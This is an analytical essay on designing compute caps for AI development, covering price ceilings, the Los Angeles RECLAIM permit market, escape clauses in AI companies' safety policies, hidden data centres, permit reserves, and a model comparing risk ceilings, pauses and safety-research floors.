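The best defence of a price ceiling is that a government may not keep a hard cap once permits become very expensive. In the steep version of the three-case example, a price ceiling of 60 leaves society 300 worse off in the high case than a hard cap of 50 units. But if the government suspended the hard cap, developers would use 120 units, the point where one more is worth nothing to them. The 70 extra units would produce 2,450 of value and do 25,550 of harm, a net loss of 23,100. The ceiling is therefore better than the hard cap if the chance of suspension in the high case is more than about 1.3%.

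That comparison assumes that the ceiling removes the risk of suspension, which is doubtful. Permits cost 70 under the hard cap, and a ceiling of 60 lowers that by only a seventh. A ceiling of 68, the right one for the harm in this example, lowers it by 2. Developers who would lobby to suspend the cap at 70 would presumably do the same at 68. A ceiling low enough to prevent that lobbying may therefore be much too low given the harm.

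### The Los Angeles smog market

RECLAIM, the permit market for smog-forming nitrogen oxides around Los Angeles, had no price ceiling, and its regulator had to improvise one. The South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD) opened the market in 1994 to more than 350 power plants, refineries and factories. The cap fell every year until 2003, and firms couldn't bank permits for later years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean* (2002) found that the caps for the first two years were 40–60% above what firms emitted. Permits cost as little as $26 a ton in 1994 and only $1,827 in 1999, so most firms put off buying pollution controls. By 1998, firms were investing in controls at about a fifth of the projected rate.

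In the summer of 2000, demand for electricity jumped while a drought cut hydropower, and power plants ran old boilers without pollution controls. The plants had received about 14% of that year's permits. According to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), they bought 67% of the permits sold that were due to expire that December. The average price of a permit for 2000 rose from $4,284 a ton in 1999 to more than $45,000. South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003) gives a record price of $62 a pound, or $124,000 a ton, in February 2001.

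Power plants kept buying permits because the electricity market paid every generator according to the highest bid, so they could pass the cost on to customers. An aluminium works had more trouble passing it on. Some firms found it more profitable to stop production and sell their permits.

If the average price passed $15,000 a ton, the rules required the agency's staff to propose changes to the programme, but didn't require them to sell extra permits. The agency's board asked for a study in October 2000 but didn't change the rules until May 2001. In the meantime, an executive order let power plants exceed their permits for a fee of $7.50 a pound, or $15,000 a ton, which was about an eighth of the record price that month.

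South Coast AQMD's *Adopt Proposed Changes to RECLAIM* (2001) set out a longer but still temporary version, which took power plants out of the main market during the energy shortage and required them to install controls by 2003 or 2004. The fee was to run through the 2004 compliance year. According to California ISO (2001), the operator of the state's electricity grid, a plant had to use up its own permits before paying the fee, and the regulator would deduct any emissions beyond those permits from the plant's 2003 allocation. The regulator would spend the fees on cutting emissions elsewhere and return the deducted permits once it had secured those cuts. The old rules had deducted any excess from the next year's allocation, so the change also gave plants longer to make up the excess.

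Emissions in the 2000 compliance year exceeded the cap by more than 5%, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002), and 43 facilities emitted more than their permits covered. The following year, the excess was less than 0.25% (South Coast AQMD, 2003). By early 2003, permits for 2002 cost less than $1 a pound. The price fell partly because the agency had removed the biggest buyers, the power plants, from the market, but 39 facilities had also applied to install controls that would cut emissions by about 2,800 tons a year. In June 2003, the board told its staff to prepare for the power plants' return at the start of 2004.

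RECLAIM supports the case for planning an exit in advance. Its hard cap didn't hold, and the regulator eventually sold permission to exceed it for $15,000 a ton, the price it had earlier chosen as a warning level. The delay rewarded plants that waited for the fee, because power plants that bought permits in 2000 had paid an average of about $25,000 a ton. EPA concluded that the programme should have had contingency plans that took effect automatically.

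A price floor might have helped more than a ceiling. EPA blamed the loose early caps for most of the programme's poor results. Emissions fell by 19% between 1994 and 2000, compared with a projected 65%, although the agency disputed such comparisons. If the regulator had withdrawn surplus permits while they cost $26, firms would have had a reason to install controls before the shortage. RECLAIM's regulator could offset emissions above the cap with cuts elsewhere, since a ton of nitrogen oxides from a power plant and a ton from a ship's engine have similar effects, but a compute regulator would have no equivalent way to offset a dangerous model.

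### Exits in AI policy

AI companies' own safety policies allow them to loosen their commitments under certain conditions without paying a fee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

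With these exits, the company itself judges whether a rival is close or careless enough, pays nothing, and faces no fixed limit on how far it may then go. If several developers each relax their safeguards when a rival does, a single careless release could also loosen all of their policies. A priced exit doesn't have this problem, because one developer's purchase doesn't entitle the others to anything.

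The US decision on Nvidia's H200 chip comes closer to a cap that can be bought out. Export rules had kept the chip out of China until December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, and it limited China to half the volume that US customers received.

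The payment depends on the chip's price, not on the harm its use might cause. If a chip sold for $30,000, the government would receive $7,500 whether the buyer trained a frontier model or ran a translation service. The volume limit isn't a fixed reserve, because it rises with US sales. The policy combines a price with discretion, since officials still have to approve the exports and paying doesn't entitle a buyer to the chips. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 has since added another approval requirement.

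### When higher prices drive users away

A cap can also fail if developers evade it, even while the government keeps it in force. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) uses a formal model of how organisations choose between governed and ungoverned ways of getting AI, based on their relative cost, to examine when making governed access more expensive reduces, does not affect or worsens uncontrolled proliferation.

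Each of these results can occur under a compute cap. Suppose an hour on a registered chip costs $2 plus the price of a permit. A hidden data centre costs $300 million to set up and then $3 for each chip-hour, including the expected penalty if the government finds it. A developer that needs 100 million hours would pay an average of $6 an hour in the hidden data centre, so it stays in the registered market until permits cost more than $4. A developer that needs 600 million hours would pay an average of $3.50, so it leaves once permits cost more than $1.50.

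If permits rise from 50 cents to $1, both developers stay and use somewhat less compute, as the regulator intended. If permits rise to $5, both leave. Once each has paid for its hidden data centre, another hour there costs $3, compared with $7 for a registered hour. Each will therefore probably use more compute than it would have openly, and nobody will inspect it. A developer that was already hiding its chips ignores the permit price.

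A ceiling of $1.50 would keep both developers in the registered market, but it might let total compute rise well above the cap. The regulator could instead raise the expected penalty for hiding compute. Each extra dollar an hour in expected penalties lets the permit price rise by another dollar before anyone leaves. Large hidden data centres are easier to find than small ones, so in practice the biggest developers may not be the first to leave.

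AI companies' customers face the same choice. If companies pass on the cost of permits, some customers may switch to models that anyone can download and run without supervision. A cap that applied only to training new models would affect the companies' prices less directly than one that also covered inference.

### Reserves, borrowing, charges and evidence

Several designs lie between an unlimited safety valve and a hard cap. The table applies each to a cap of 100 units, with 5 units set aside where the design requires extra permits.

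| Design | Largest possible overshoot | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reserve | 5 | Nobody at the time: sales begin automatically at a set price |
| Reserve borrowed from later caps | 5 in one year, none over time if repaid | Sales are automatic, but a later government must collect the debt |
| Rising charge below a hard cap | None | Legislators, who set the charges in advance |
| Extra compute released on safety evidence | 5 | A regulator or independent assessor |
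| Ceiling on assessed risk | No limit on compute | Independent assessors |

Suppose the 5 reserve permits cost 60 each and total use may not exceed 105 units. The first unit beyond the cap is worth 63 to developers in a year of moderate demand and 100 in a year of extreme demand. In both years, each further unit is worth 1 less. The first unit beyond the cap does 50 of damage, and each further unit does 9 more than the one before.

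| Policy | Use and permit price, moderate demand | Use and permit price, extreme demand | Net gain over a hard cap of 100 (moderate; extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 100 | 100 at 63 | 100 at 100 | 0; 0 |
| Reserve of 5 at 60 | 103 at 60 | 105 at 95 | −6; 125 |
| Unlimited permits at 60 | 103 at 60 | 140 at 60 | −6; −6,000 |

With moderate demand, developers buy three permits from the reserve and never reach the hard limit, so the reserve works just as a safety valve would. With extreme demand, they buy all five reserve permits and the price rises to 95. The hard limit then prevents nearly all the damage that an unlimited valve would do. The reserve also improves on the hard cap, because the best total in this example is 105. If a dangerous threshold lay at 103, developers would cross it in the extreme case.

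But the reserve barely reduces the pressure to abandon the cap. In the extreme case, it lowers the permit price from 100 to 95. Developers who think 100 is intolerable will ask the government to remove the limit of 105 too. The scheme is in effect a hard cap of 105 with a minimum price of 60 for the last five permits, and a government that can't defend a cap of 100 may not be able to defend one of 105.

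The set price also creates a windfall for whoever gets the reserve permits, because they pay 60 for something worth 95. Developers would compete for these permits by rushing to be first in line or by lobbying. The regulator could instead auction the reserve with a minimum bid of 60. If negotiators chose a cap of 100 permits because they thought anything above it was dangerous, the regulator should issue only 95 at first and hold back the last five, as California did when it filled its first reserve from within the cap.

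With a borrowed reserve, the 5 extra permits come out of next year's cap, which falls to 95. This is RECLAIM's make-good rule applied to the whole industry. The rule fails if demand stays high. Developers could use 105 units this year, then borrow 5 permits every later year to keep their use at 100, and never return the 5 they owed. A government could prevent this by banning new borrowing until the industry has returned the permits it already owes, but it would have to enforce the ban just when permits were most expensive.

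Repayment also works differently for compute because algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, 5 units next year do the work of 30 today, so developers who repay unit for unit give up more effective compute than they borrowed. But repayment doesn't undo a dangerous training run that the borrowed units made possible. RECLAIM had a stricter rule for small and new facilities, which could buy extra permits at the same $7.50 a pound only if the agency had already secured the offsetting cuts. A compute regulator could likewise require developers to retire registered chips before receiving extra permits.

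Calero proposes, for each company, a charge that rises as compute use approaches a hard cap, so that it discourages use before the limit is reached. Suppose the charge is zero up to 80 units and then rises by 5 with each further unit, reaching 100 at the cap. In a normal year, when the next unit beyond the cap would be worth 50, developers stop at about 92 units. They stop at about 94 in the moderate case and use exactly 100 in the extreme case. The charge leaves some room below the cap in most years and gives developers early warning that compute is becoming scarce, which firms in RECLAIM lacked while permits cost almost nothing.

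The drawback is that developers forgo about eight useful units in a normal year. The charge also offers no relief once they reach the cap, so if demand grew beyond the extreme case, the government would again have to decide whether to hold the cap or suspend it.

### Extra compute in return for safety evidence

A regulator could release the reserve only to developers that show their extra runs are safe. Developers could then not draw on the reserve just by paying, and it would not open automatically in the years when demand was highest. The weakness of this approach is that the safety evidence may be poor.

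Suppose 10% of the extra runs that developers propose are dangerous, and a safety test approves every harmless run but catches only 80% of the dangerous ones. About 2% of the approved runs are then dangerous. If developers can revise their applications and make up to five independent attempts, a dangerous run has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and the dangerous share of approved runs rises to about 7%. The regulator would have to count failed attempts against the developer and choose the assessors itself, so that developers couldn't pick a lenient one.

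The developer would also need evidence about the model that the extra compute will produce, which doesn't exist at the time of the application. Tests of the current model help only if its safety measures still work on a more capable one. An assessor might therefore release the extra compute in stages and test the model after each, although this works only if dangerous abilities show up before they can do harm.

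Assessors will face the most pressure to approve a run when the permit price is high. A fixed reserve limits the damage if they give in, since even an assessor who approved every application could release only five units. Without one, evidence-based release could become a discretionary exit like those in company policies, but controlled by a government official.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

One option from the AI Futures Project would limit risk instead of compute, for example to 1% a month for each company. Developers could use any amount of compute as long as independent assessors judged that the risk stayed low. Gan studies this option and the project's three others. One is a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers. Another sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%, which would leave at most 5% for capability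 research. The last is a lag that keeps the newest models, such as those from the past nine months, out of AI research. Gan adds two variants, for six rules in total.

| Rule | What the company must do | Setting in Gan's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research | 25% for safety, 7.7% left for capability research |
| Customer-only pause | Stop all capability and safety research | 12 months, starting in month 10 |
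| Pause with safety research | Move capability compute to safety research | 12 months, starting in month 1.5 |
| Research-model lag | Use only older models for capability research | 21 months |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | No delay to development |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down when risk reaches the limit, and move the freed compute to safety research | About 1.6% a month for each of three companies |

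At full speed, the company in the model spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. The monthly rate at which a catastrophe becomes likely is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. $h(F)$ is the risk of running a model of that capability for a month, and $k(F)$ is the risk from each further step in capability. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so the company runs risky models for longer.

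Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. One is that a system of safety cases would cut the chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff from 75% to about 40%. Treating that system as a 12-month pause at the start implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk. Moving all the company's compute into safety research gives the researchers 20 times as much, but they learn only 2.7 times as fast because of assumed diminishing returns.

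The rules that fix the use of compute also fix the length of the delay, however much safety research achieves. Under the risk ceiling, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as the project's judgements imply, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

The ceiling also does not reliably lower total risk. Gan tested ten versions of how safety research might work. The compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The risk ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, so the ceiling slows the company when its models are already dangerous. If the extra research then achieves little, the company runs those models for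 longer.

The research-model lag has a similar weakness, with effects on the chance of catastrophe that range from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12. If safety research achieved nothing, the lag would raise that chance by 16.8 points and the compute floors by 5.4. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that a sudden burst of progress is no more dangerous per step than gradual progress, and many people who worry about pauses believe it is more dangerous.

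A monthly limit also does little by itself to restrict the total risk. It allows the three companies a combined risk of about 4.9% a month. If they ran at that limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed without any rule. In Gan's simulations the companies stay below the limit most of the time, so the total risk is much lower. But a regulator concerned with total risk would do better to set a budget for the whole period.

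### Learning first

Gan also looks for a plan that meets both the risk ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. In the most successful plan, the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. By then the company's compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety.

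This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the project's judgements imply. Below 57%, no plan can keep both promises, and between 57% and 69% it is unknown whether any plan can. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as the judgements imply, the plan of this kind that takes the least value from customers would begin with only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would lose 4.1% of their five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

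A compute cap would make this plan harder to carry out but not unworkable. The plan relies on compute growing during the first year. In a simpler version of the model, where all the risk comes from running models, safety research must be about 3% more productive than the theoretical minimum if compute doubles every six months, and 17% more productive if compute doesn't grow.

The case for learning first also depends on early safety research still protecting much later models. If half of that knowledge became useless during the takeoff and safety research became three times as productive by the end, the best time for a year's pause would move from the beginning to month 9. But a later pause can't undo an earlier breach of the risk ceiling, so the regulator may not be able to wait.

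The numbers illustrate one group's judgements. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10% for the chance of a catastrophe, far below the project's 75%. Lowering the full-speed risk in the model leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, it would be easier to meet. The model also assumes that the company obeys, that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that a rival matters only through the one-year deadline.

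Its most demanding assumption is that assessors can measure the monthly risk. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and at 2% the chance would be 78%. Assessors could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which of these risks a company was running. They would have to rely on tests and arguments, and companies would have a strong interest in the result. A hard limit on compute could serve as a backstop, since an auditor can count chips even when assessors disagree about the danger.

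Even with perfect measurement, safety research could prove less productive than the regulator hoped. If the law doesn't specify in advance whether to relax the risk ceiling or the deadline in that case, officials will have to decide while a rival is catching up, much as RECLAIM's regulator had to set its fee during an electricity crisis.
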